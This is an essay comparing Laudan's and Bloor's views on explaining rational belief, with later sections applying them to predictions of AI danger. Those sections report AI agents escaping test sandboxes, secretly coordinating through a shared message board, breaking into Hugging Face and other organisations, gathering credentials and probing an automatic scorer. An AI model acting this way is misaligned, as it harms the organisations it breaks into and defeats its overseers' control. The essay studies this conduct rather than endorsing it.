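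Kusch states the strong view more exactly as reductive sociologism, which holds that each kind of argument is identical with some kind of social fact and that laws link the two, such as a law that societies with a certain structure accept arguments of a certain type. Shahryari reports that Bloor described himself to Kusch as committed to this version. Kusch thinks a weaker version suits Bloor's work better. It identifies particular arguments with particular social institutions but denies that strict laws connect their kinds.

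Either version leaves Bloor open to Shahryari's charge of contradiction. Rationalists who explain beliefs by reasons would already be using social causes, yet Bloor calls their explanations asymmetrical, which assumes that reasons and social causes differ in type. Shahryari points out that this conflict remains even if symmetry, as a rule of method, cannot conflict with Bloor's claim about what reasons are. It doesn't help to say that people classify causes by agreement and might classify them differently elsewhere, because Bloor uses both classifications himself.

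Besides the suggestion that reasons are only partly social, Shahryari offers Bloor another possible reply. Reasons and social causes could be the same type of cause but operate at different levels. Rationalists would then stop at a shallower level when explaining rational beliefs and go to a deeper one when explaining irrational beliefs. Their explanations would be asymmetrical despite using only one type of cause.

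This repair is promising, and Bloor's wording suggests a simpler version. In 2011 he called rational causes "a species of social causes". Poodles and wolves are both canines, but someone who blamed wolves for every attack on sheep, without checking for poodles, would still be treating the two differently. Bloor could likewise object that rationalists use one species of social cause to explain beliefs they approve of and another to explain the rest.

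The repair, however, brings back Freedman's question of how finely to sort causes. If the symmetry principle accepts any kind of social cause, rationalists already satisfy it. If it requires the same kind for both sides, Laudan can repeat his argument from reasoning. Bloor's remaining objection is to deciding what to look for before looking, and it does not depend on whether reasons are social.

### A sociology of the rational

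Laudan's 1981 paper left room for a sociology of the rational, the study of why cultures count certain things as good reasons. He did not think this threatened his arationality assumption. A sociologist might discover why chemists came to care so much about weighing what went into a reaction and what came out, but the chemists' measurements, judged by that standard, would still explain why they accepted oxygen.

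The concession makes it hard for Laudan to deny that sociologists can help explain why chemists came to believe in oxygen. If the chemists would have stayed with phlogiston under a different standard, then whatever led them to adopt the standard they used is part of the history of that belief. Laudan can fairly say that it is a more distant part, and that a historian of the oxygen theory need not always go back so far.

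Iseda distinguishes two senses of "social". In the first, social factors are influences from outside scientific reasoning, like class or political pressure. In the second, science is social because a community with its own norms and procedures produces it. Science could be social in the second sense and still be thoroughly rational. Harry Collins seems to have had something like this in mind when he told Franklin that "'reasonableness' is a social category".

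Laudan could accept much of "The Sociology of Reasons" if Bloor meant only that reasons are social in the second sense. But Bloor also traces scientists' judgements to their goals and interests, and he thinks that no standard determines how it applies to the next case. On his view, a sociologist who has explained why chemists valued weighing still has to explain why they took a particular weighing to count against phlogiston. Laudan would explain that judgement by the chemists' reasons.

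The sociologist Stephen Cole doubted that his colleagues could do even the first part. In a 1992 criticism that Iseda discusses, he granted that they had shown social influences on scientists' daily work, but found that they had not linked those influences to the content of a theory, such as the equation E = mc². Iseda proposes rationality as the link. Scientists' standards of reasoning would explain why they accepted the equation, and the institutions of science would explain how they came to have those standards and keep to them. He offers this as a research programme and has not yet carried it out for any equation.

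## Which approach is the scientific one

Bloor wanted the sociology of knowledge to be a science. In his 1976 book, he advises anyone who wants to account for scientific knowledge "to adopt the scientific method itself". Restivo quotes and rejects this advice in *Red Black and Objective*. Brown, in *The Rational and the Social*, calls the strong programme Bloor's "science of science". The title of Laudan's 1981 paper, "The Pseudo-Science of Science?", seems to play on this ambition, which Laudan disputes there at some length.

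The label "scientific" mattered because Bloor used it against the philosophers. He thought it unscientific to judge a belief first and then choose the kind of explanation based on that judgment, and he offered his four tenets as the scientific alternative. He pointed out that physiologists explain healthy bodies as well as sick ones, and that students of mechanics explain bridges that stand as well as bridges that fall. By the same reasoning, sociologists should explain correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones.

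### Laudan's case against the label

Laudan replied that nobody can certify the strong programme as a science without knowing what distinguishes science from everything else, and that nobody knows this. *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (Laudan 1983) supports this with a history of failed attempts to define science. Aristotle thought that scientific knowledge was certain and explained things by their causes. But Galileo refused to speculate about the causes of free fall and still claimed to have a science of motion, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most thinkers had accepted that any scientific theory might need correcting. Philosophers then looked for a distinctive scientific method, but could not agree on what it was.

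Popper later proposed that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it. Laudan objected that astrology and the flat-earth theory would then count as scientific, provided their believers named an observation that would change their minds. He concluded that the sciences have too little in common for any such test to work. Some scientific theories are well tested and others are highly speculative. Cosmologists have weaker evidence for many of their assumptions than carpenters have for the claim that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint.

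Benda recounts that Laudan also examined each of Bloor's tenets. Laudan argued that the search for causes does not distinguish science from other fields, because classical kinematics describes how bodies move without covering what moves them, while theologians often discuss causes. He did not think impartiality or reflexivity was unique to science either.

The four tenets require so little that an astrologer could satisfy them all. Suppose he traces everyone's beliefs to the positions of the planets at their birth. He looks for causes, explains true and false beliefs alike, uses the same type of cause for both, and explains his own belief in astrology in the same way. But he has no good evidence that the planets affect what people believe.

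Laudan thought the symmetry principle went against scientific practice, because scientists readily use different models for causes that work differently. He concluded that philosophers who explain rational and irrational beliefs differently are closer to science than Bloor is.

The history of science does not clearly favour Laudan or Bloor. Aristotle's followers had one set of principles for the heavens and another for falling bodies, because the two seemed to behave differently, and Newton later explained both by gravity. But physicists then found that gravity and electricity could not account for the atomic nucleus, and added new forces. In both cases, scientists learned by investigating how many kinds of cause they needed. This counts against anyone who decides the number beforehand, whether by insisting on one type of cause or by reserving a separate type for beliefs they approve of.

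Laudan did not use this vocabulary very consistently. In 1981 he titled his paper "The Pseudo-Science of Science?", though he phrased it as a question. Two years later he urged philosophers to give up the words "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" as "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us", suited to politicians and "Scottish sociologists of knowledge".

### The piano pupil

Bloor agreed that there is no universal criterion of science, because he regarded science as a social institution that changes. But he denied needing one. He compared himself to a piano pupil, who may be unable to say what is distinctive about her teacher's playing but can still try to imitate it. In the same way, people pick up habits of thought from examples of scientific work and apply them to other subjects. Bloor added that Kuhn and Hesse believed science itself develops this way, from one case to the next.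 The comparison also fits what he told Briatte about how the programme grew out of its founders' scientific training.

Laudan cannot easily reject this answer, because he grants that most of us agree about clear cases of science, such as the major theories of physics and chemistry. A pupil needs only clear cases to imitate. Laudan himself relied on such cases when he appealed to what scientists do with different models.

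The comparison with a piano pupil is flawed because the pupil has a teacher who can hear her wrong notes. A sociologist who models her work on physics has no such teacher, since physicists are not experts on why people believe things. She also has to decide what to copy. Galileo measured how bodies fall without investigating why, whereas a physiologist looks for the causes of a fever, and both are good examples of science.

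Bloor's own philosophy makes this worse for him. He held that past uses of a concept never settle how it applies to a new case. If so, past examples of science cannot settle whether the strong programme is a science. Bloor may call it scientific, and others may come to agree, but he cannot say that the examples required them to. The piano pupil therefore gives him a reasonable defence of his right to use the word, but no proof that his approach is more scientific than Laudan's.

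Hesse, who had taught Bloor, had a different worry. In her essay in the volume edited by Hronszky and colleagues, she observes that he tended to treat the methods of natural science, such as the search for testable laws, as the right ones for sociology. But the strong programme asks sociologists to examine science as they would any other institution, and she thought this should include asking whether its methods suit sociology. Restivo goes further and wants sociologists to begin without a preference for any one form of inquiry, because otherwise they cannot develop a full critique of science.

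Hesse noted that supporters of the programme had more recently accepted the ordinary standards of historical research. One of her examples of social history shows how those standards work. Paul Forman argued that German physicists gave up strict causality in quantum physics after the First World War because they were surrounded by intellectuals hostile to mechanistic science, and that developments within physics do not explain the change. John Hendry replied with evidence that the quantum physicists were more isolated from that culture than Forman had allowed.

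Forman and Hendry could argue about this without deciding whether Forman's history was a science, because their dispute depended on the evidence about the physicists. Laudan recommended much the same approach in 1983, when he said that we should ask how well founded a claim is and forget about its scientific status. That is good advice, and it means we can't rank the strong programme above or below its rivals until we examine the explanations it has produced.

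### Baur and the historians of the Church

In his 1984 conference paper, Bloor stopped defending his own credentials and attacked those of the philosophers. He argued that they were repeating a mistake from church history that the German theologian Ferdinand Christian Baur (1792–1860) had exposed.

Baur and his colleagues at Tübingen studied the Bible as they would any other historical document. He argued that Christian doctrine had emerged from conflict and compromise between parties in the early Church, especially the followers of Peter and those of Paul. For each text he looked for what he called its "tendency", the purpose and interest behind it. Where the tendency changed from one letter to another, he suspected that the letters had different authors. In the end he accepted only four of the letters that bear Paul's name as his: Romans, Galatians and the two to the Corinthians.

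Baur did not try to decide which party had the better theology, and he did not intend to attack Christianity, although many people accused him of it. Bloor thinks that sociologists of science have been misunderstood in the same way.

Baur called the approach he opposed supernaturalism. Its followers believed that Christian dogma was a uniquely powerful truth that had unfolded through the apostles and their successors. They divided the history of the Church into "authentically apostolic truth" and "heretical falsification". When two parties quarrelled, supernaturalists explained the correct doctrine by divine inspiration and the incorrect one by ambition, ignorance or sin.

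Bloor thinks that philosophers such as Lakatos and Laudan tell the history of science like a religious history, with reason in place of inspiration and irrationality in place of heresy. To show this, he takes Laudan's statement that we need not look for the causes of an action if the thinker did the rational thing, and rewrites it to be about religion. In his version, when a Christian believes what is orthodox, "we need enquire no further into the causes ...", but when he believes something heretical, "even if he believes it to be orthodox", we need a further explanation.

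Few historians today would accept the rewritten sentence, and Bloor wants readers to reject the original too. But he chose the sentence that suited him best, since the arationality assumption is more demanding than that sentence. If the assumption were rewritten in the same way, sociologists should leave a Christian's belief alone only if its orthodoxy explained why he held it. Orthodoxy would most obviously explain his belief if he held it because the Church taught it, which is already a social explanation.

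### How far the comparison holds

Bloor admitted that his analogy was imperfect because he had played down Baur's debt to the philosopher Hegel, but Laudan differs from the supernaturalists in more serious ways.

Unlike the supernaturalists, Laudan does not exempt a belief from sociological explanation on the grounds that it is true, since he had conceded that truth makes no difference to how we should explain beliefs. The supernaturalists exempted orthodox doctrine because they thought it true. Arius, for example, was a fourth-century priest whom the Church condemned for teaching that God the Father had created the Son. He argued from scripture, as his opponents did. A supernaturalist would explain his teaching by pride or ambition, and his opponents' teaching by its truth. Laudan would want to know what reasons each side had, and might well find that both had reasoned their way to their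 beliefs.

The reasons Laudan appeals to are also events in people's minds, and historians can find evidence of them. A chemist's notebook may show that she weighed a metal before and after burning it, was puzzled by the result, and changed her theory the following month. Historians may likewise learn from a bishop's letters that he felt inspired, but no document can show that the inspiration came from God.

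This difference also answers an argument Bloor draws from Baur's critics. They asked why theological disputes ever end, if no divine reality impresses itself on the people involved. Bloor thinks philosophers who say reality or reason guides scientists are just as mystical as those critics. But a historian can say which measurements persuaded scientists that the earth bulges at the equator, and check whether they changed their minds after hearing of the measurements. Baur's critics had no comparable evidence of divine influence.

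Bloor's comparison is more apt when Laudan speaks of good reasons. The chemist's notebook shows that she reasoned, but the historian has to judge whether she reasoned well, just as the church historian judged that the bishop's inspiration came from God. The comparison therefore applies to Laudan's 1977 rule, under which the historian's approval helps to decide when the search for causes may stop, but not to his 1981 definition of rational belief, which does not require the reasons to be good.

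Bloor mentions in a note that supernaturalism had a Catholic and a Protestant version. Catholics found the true history of doctrine in the Church, while Protestants thought the Church was corrupt and found that history in the individuals who had opposed the Church. The same medieval heretic might therefore need a worldly explanation in a Catholic history but not in a Protestant one. Laudan's rule carries a similar risk, as the case of Newton's belief in absolute space showed.

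Baur is not an ideal model for Bloor. He refused to ask whether the emperor Constantine became a Christian for religious or political reasons, because he thought that only the political fact mattered and that nobody could know what Constantine was thinking. This may be sensible for an emperor who left little evidence of his private thoughts. But historians who treated a chemist with well-kept notebooks this way would ignore some of the best evidence of why she believed what she did. They would also go against Bloor's own advice to stay open to every kind of cause.

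Not all of Baur's results were sound. Most New Testament scholars now accept seven of Paul's letters as genuine, including three that Baur rejected. But they also agree that Paul did not write some of the other letters attributed to him, and a historian who stopped asking questions whenever a text was orthodox would not have found that out.

The comparison is therefore a fair warning against letting approval of a belief end the search for its causes, although it does not show that good reasons are as mysterious as divine inspiration. Bloor cites studies of science in which continuing the search seems to have been worthwhile, including Donald MacKenzie's history of British statistics. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule disagreed about how to measure the association between traits, such as eye colour, that people can sort into classes but not measure on a scale. Pearson insisted that the measure should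 resemble the one for traits like height, and Yule did not. MacKenzie connected this with Pearson's work on eugenics, for which Pearson wanted to compare how strongly people inherit both kinds of trait. Pearson's choice made good sense given that aim, and we understand the choice better when we know why he had the aim.

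## Laudan's rule applied to correct and mistaken predictions of AI danger

Warnings about artificial intelligence make a good test of the arationality assumption, because events have begun to settle some of them while most of the people who made them are still around to argue. Once the outcome is known, people can easily assume that those who were right had seen the evidence and that those who were wrong had given in to fear, fashion or money.

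Under Laudan's rule, sociologists may explain a correct prediction if the person had no good reason for it, but not a mistaken one if good reasons explain why the person made it. Suppose two people predicted in 2020 that an AI system would break into a company's computers by 2026. One had studied how such systems behave when their training rewards cheating, and the other had seen it happen in a film. Both were right, but Laudan's rule lets sociologists explain only the second person's prediction, while Bloor would study both.

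### A procedure for predictions

Applied to a prediction, the rule amounts to four steps.

1. Establish what the person predicted, and on what date.
2. List the reasons she had on that date, and check that her belief came from them.
3. Judge those reasons by the standards of the time, and against the rival views then on offer.
4. Look for social causes only if her reasons do not explain the belief.

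Vague predictions cause trouble at the first step because a historian cannot say whether they have come true. One example may be instrumental convergence, the thesis that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, thinks people have used the term so loosely that the thesis perhaps never made a meaningful prediction. A historian can still ask why someone believes such a thesis.

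At the second step, someone who explains in 2026 why he was right in 2008 may be giving arguments he learned after 2008. Even a document from 2008 shows only that he could give reasons by then, and he may have thought of them after making up his mind.

The third step depends on what counts as a rational belief, and Newton-Smith's test can give a different answer from Laudan's 1977 count of solved problems. Bloor would object to the fourth step.

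### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and unusually definite prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its makers designed it very carefully, he said, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

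He reached this conclusion by a chain of reasoning. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Improving its own software helps with the goal from then on, so a powerful system will try to improve itself, and it will remove inconsistencies that waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such waste behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A chess robot of this kind can't play chess once someone turns it off, and extra energy and computing power would help it play. If its makers put barriers in the way, it will treat them as problems to solve.

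The rival view in 2008, which Omohundro mentions, was that a system with a harmless goal would be harmless. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that. The argument's weak point is its assumption that powerful systems will come to resemble the agents in economics textbooks. In the talk he gave no example of an AI system that had behaved as he described. His illustrations included rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres, and the money people spend on self-improvement.

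Omohundro probably passes Newton-Smith's test, since his conclusion follows fairly well from what he believed about rational agents. He does less well by Laudan's 1977 measure, because his theory had hardly any observed facts to explain. It may have been rational to work on the idea but not to accept it, so a sociologist could ask why he was so sure that "almost every" powerful system would behave this way.

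There is some evidence that Omohundro's reasoning produced his belief. He said that systems would protect their goals from change, but he listed three exceptions and credited one of them to Carl Shulman. People who adjust a claim to fit a counterexample usually hold it at least partly because of the argument. A sociologist could still explain why Omohundro accepted the premise, as with the astronomer who counted virtues, if he had simply absorbed the economists' picture of rationality during his education.

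### Did the events of 2026 match the prediction?

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Companies run such tests in isolated computing environments called sandboxes.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the more serious case. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had turned a piece of shared software into a message board. Cotra, who took part in an outside investigation, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that 1,200 separate agents found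 a way to communicate and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Most were looking for information about the automatic scorer, not for the answers to their tasks, which they already had a way to work out. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, but the one OpenAI was using made no such check.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs of its own model, Claude. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

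Omohundro's remark about barriers fits the OpenAI case closely. The agents treated the sandbox as an obstacle and broke into other machines. Some set aside their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. In a smaller example from one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. The money was only a means to its assigned goal, which is what Omohundro had said about resources.

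Other parts of the prediction were less accurate. Omohundro expected systems to protect themselves, but Cotra found that agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early. He also expected them to guard their goals, but OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the causes of the incident. His defenders could answer that the agents changed their methods but kept their final goal. Philosophers had already challenged this part of the theory. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler helped write, argues that an agent can pursue its goals rationally without trying to preserve them.

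Anthropic's case is a poorer match, because the company found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own or deliberately trying to escape. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but one older model carried on after recognising this. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the models had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

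The causes also differ from those Omohundro gave. He derived the drives from what any capable system would find useful. OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating, and to tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Taylor (2026) argues more generally in *Misguided power-seeking* that training can give models a tendency to seek power even where power would not help them.

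Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model misbehaved less before that training. The tendency therefore depended heavily on training, and capability alone did not produce it. Omohundro could reply that the company's usual training had counteracted the drive in the original model. His definition allows for this, but it also protects him from refutation, because he can explain any well-behaved system by saying that its makers counteracted the drives. He also set no date, so the passing of time could not refute the prediction.

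On a fair reading, events have borne out Omohundro's claims about barriers, access and resources, but not yet the rest. We can infer little from this about how well he reasoned. If an engineer predicts that a bridge will collapse because its steel is too thin, and a flood then carries it away, she was right that it would collapse, but the flood does not vindicate her calculations. Omohundro did better than that, since the agents do seem to have sought access because it was useful. Still, a historian would have to judge his 2008 argument the same way even if no agent had broken out of its sandbox.

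### OpenAI's fear of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It said people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. Over the following months it released progressively larger versions. When it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

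OpenAI had reasons for its fear, since its staff had read the model's output and knew that spammers and propagandists already paid people to write such material. On the rival view, the danger was slight and openness would help researchers more than criminals. OpenAI did not claim to have refuted this view. It called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, which is a social explanation. Under Laudan's rule, they should first have shown that the stated reasons were too weak to account for the decision, or that OpenAI did not act on them.

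Whether the fear was mistaken depends on how one words it. OpenAI said that people could misuse the model, and nine months without apparent misuse do not refute that claim. Many readers took the announcement to mean that misuse would soon follow, and this stronger prediction failed. The test was imperfect, though, because for most of that time OpenAI withheld the version it worried about most. Precautions taken in response to a warning may prevent the events that would have confirmed it.

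### Reassurances that failed

The rule applies equally to people who said there was nothing to worry about. Before July 2026, OpenAI's staff believed that their sandbox, which they had tested and validated, would hold. The agents escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about. If the tests were good by the standards of the time, the staff's belief was well reasoned but false, and Laudan would not seek a social explanation for it.

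By July, however, there was contrary evidence inside the company. In late May one team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. They could reasonably go on trusting the sandbox, although OpenAI as a whole had grounds for doubt. Bloor complained about this ambiguity between individuals and groups. Laudan's rule would bar sociologists from explaining what those people believed, but would allow research into why the warning did not reach them, since that is a question about an institution.

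Anthropic flatly stated in its instructions that Claude had no internet access. The company later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that careful checks beforehand would have helped. Trust in a specialist firm is a reason to believe the claim, but a weak one if neither side has checked the connection. A sociologist could ask how the two organisations divided responsibility for the connection.

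The economist Joshua Gans offered a more theoretical reassurance. Philosophers had imagined an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes all the world's resources to do so. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, used a formal model to show that such an AI might refrain from developing the power to do this, because it would first have to create something more capable than itself and would then face the same control problem that humans face with AI. He had described the argument in a 2017 post on the blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, where he called it preliminary and said only that it might give "some comfort".

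The OpenAI incident did not test this model, because none of the agents was a superintelligence deciding whether to build another, but it did overturn a different belief. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) explains that he had argued for waiting for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading the outside investigators' report, he decided that the evidence had arrived, much sooner than he had imagined. His optimism in 2018 and his alarm in August 2026 rested on different reasons, and a historian has to judge each by what Gans knew at the time.

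Some reassurances about AI have held up. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, rejected the idea that we should be afraid even of simple chess algorithms. Eight years later, owners can still switch off ordinary chess programs. The writer had searched online for someone who shared his criticism and found nobody, so deference to colleagues can hardly explain his view.

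### The four combinations

The table sorts these cases by whether the person had reasons beforehand and whether the predicted event happened.

| | Borne out | Not borne out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned | Omohundro's warning that AI systems would work around barriers and seek access nobody had given them; the Utrecht writer's confidence about simple chess programs | The fear in 2019 that people would soon misuse GPT-2; OpenAI's trust in its tested sandbox |
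| Unreasoned | Constructed case: a man has expected machines to escape from laboratories ever since he saw a film as a boy | Constructed case: a woman was sure in June 2026 that no AI agent could leave a test environment, because her friends laughed at the idea |

Under Laudan's rule, sociologists may explain why people believed poorly reasoned predictions of AI danger, but not well-reasoned ones where the reasons were good enough to explain the belief. Bloor would allow sociological explanations in all these cases. Neither would treat correct predictions differently from mistaken ones.

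The cases in the bottom row are invented because documented ones are hard to find. People rarely publish a prediction and admit that they had no reason for it, and those who absorbed a belief from their surroundings can usually give an argument for it when asked. The written record therefore makes forecasters look more reasoned than they were. Historians would need diaries, private messages or interviews to find predictions made without reasons. Someone who followed Laudan's rule might never look for such material, because the published reasons would seem to explain the predictions.

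### Why a good score does not show good reasoning

Forecasters often measure their success with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose in January 2026 Ruth and Tom each forecast whether an AI agent will break out of a test and into another company's systems that year. Ruth says 90% and Tom says 10%. The event happens, so Ruth scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Tom scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

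Ruth's score is far better, but she may have taken her figure from a thriller, while Tom may have studied the records of earlier tests and found that they supported about 10%. If 10% was the right figure on the evidence then available, Tom could expect an average score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and Ruth could expect 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Tom would then have made the better forecast and been unlucky. But their scores would be the same if Ruth had studied the records and Tom had simply assumed that an event that had never happened never would.

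A long run of forecasts is more informative, because luck tends to even out. If Ruth kept scoring well on hundreds of separate questions, she would probably be using a good method. Laudan would still want to know her reasons, because she might be copying her figures from a friend.

### Believing what respected colleagues believe

Most people who worry about AI rely on someone else to some extent. Gans relied on the investigators who had read the agents' messages. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, as saying there was a "consensus" that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". Coxon may have formed his own opinion first and cited his colleagues' agreement to support it. A recent hire who says the same thing may be relying only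 on that agreement.

Suppose there are two such newcomers. One has learned that her worried colleagues run the safety tests and have been right about earlier models. The other is afraid of looking naive to her colleagues. Both believe in the danger because their colleagues do, but only the first has a reason to think it is real. Newton-Smith's test easily distinguishes the two cases, and under Laudan's rule sociologists would explain only the second newcomer's belief.

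But the first newcomer's reason is itself the social fact that people she respects hold a certain opinion, and its strength depends on how they came to hold it. Suppose a colleague is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it is not. If three worried colleagues made up their minds independently, her odds that the danger is real should be multiplied by eight, so that odds of one to eight become even. If two of them copied the third, her odds should only double, to one to four. To know which calculation is right, she has to answer sociological questions about how opinions spread through the company, whom it hires, and whether people who disagree tend to leave.

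Laudan's order of work fails here because the appraisal depends partly on sociological findings. He could reply that the newcomer's belief is rational if she had good reason to think her colleagues independent, whether or not they were. That reply preserves the rule for her belief, but it does not help anyone judge how strongly the consensus supports that belief. The same applies to engineers who trusted a sandbox because the security team had approved it.

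Salvaggio offers a social explanation. He thinks people in the AI industry habitually describe what models do as intentional, which adds to the alarm. One of his examples is Coxon's view that the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. Under Laudan's rule, we should first check the reasons for this view, and they were good. Eleven days before Coxon resigned, Cotra had published the finding that most of the attackers wanted information about the scorer. Coxon's larger fear for humanity goes well beyond that finding and would need its own reasons. Salvaggio may still be right that the industry's vocabulary made "strategy" seem the natural word.

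### Predictions of extinction

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen disagrees, and worries more about people using AI to hurt other people. The outcome is not yet known, and only Franzen's view could ever be scored as correct, because extinction would leave no one to score Hubinger's.

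Suppose one forecast gives a 10% chance of human extinction within the decade and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, their squared-error scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, where lower is better. If it does not, the scores are 0.81 and about 0.98, but nobody will be alive to calculate them. Every score that anyone calculates will therefore favour the lower forecast, and a person who says 0% without thinking will have a perfect record. Yet survival is only weak evidence for the lower forecast. It has a 90% chance on the first forecast and a 99% chance on the second, so it should shift the odds towards the second by a factor of only 1.1.

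Some predictions of extinction are conditional as well. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anybody built it. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviewed how well the book's argument had held up and recounted the summer's break-ins at length. The break-ins support one part of the argument, that AI systems would work around human controls. They do not show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system, and OpenAI did regain control of its agents. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Her judgement is informed, but there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance.

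None of the four steps requires an outcome, so a historian could apply them to Hubinger's estimate today. She would need his argument as well as his number, since she can't appraise a bare probability. But her own opinion of the danger may bias her appraisal. If she thinks extinction is far-fetched, she may find Hubinger's reasons poor and look for social pressures on people who work at AI companies. If she shares his fear, she may find Franzen's reasons poor and ask what journalists gain by being reassuring. In settled cases she can at least set her opinion aside and work from the record of what people knew. In this case she is one of the people still trying to work out what the evidence supports, so she would do well to have someone who disagrees with her check the third step.

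## When both sides of the AI risk dispute have reasons

Laudan's rule is hardest to defend when informed people argue a question through and still disagree. If both sides have reasoned well, the rule leaves sociologists nothing to explain, yet, as Bloor's limiting case showed, good reasoning cannot explain why the two sides disagree. The dispute over AI risk is a useful test because researchers have recorded what both sides believe, and why, before anyone knows the outcome. Historians who use these records can be sure that nobody improved their reasons in hindsight.

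### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade others.

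The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Laudan could explain part of this gap by the evidence each side had. AI researchers know things about AI systems that generalists don't, and superforecasters may know more about how often dramatic predictions fail. Four months of argument should have spread some of that knowledge, but critics doubted that it had. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", had barely encountered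 the arguments about extinction before. If he was right, the two sides may have disagreed only because they did not yet understand each other.

The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every other cause of extinction in the tournament, though the difference was largest for AI. Evidence about AI cannot explain why they thought extinction from nuclear war was more likely. Bloor might attribute their higher estimates to belonging to communities that study threats for a living. But their beliefs could instead have influenced their choice of career, since someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely has little reason to spend a career studying it. The Institute recruited people who had already chosen their careers, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

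### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
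| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

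So the experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it. Bloor would want to study a tendency like that, and Laudan could not explain it by the evidence about AI alone. But a handful of questions is little evidence for a theory.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The test therefore favoured people who expect little change, and much of the dispute is about whether to expect little change in AI.

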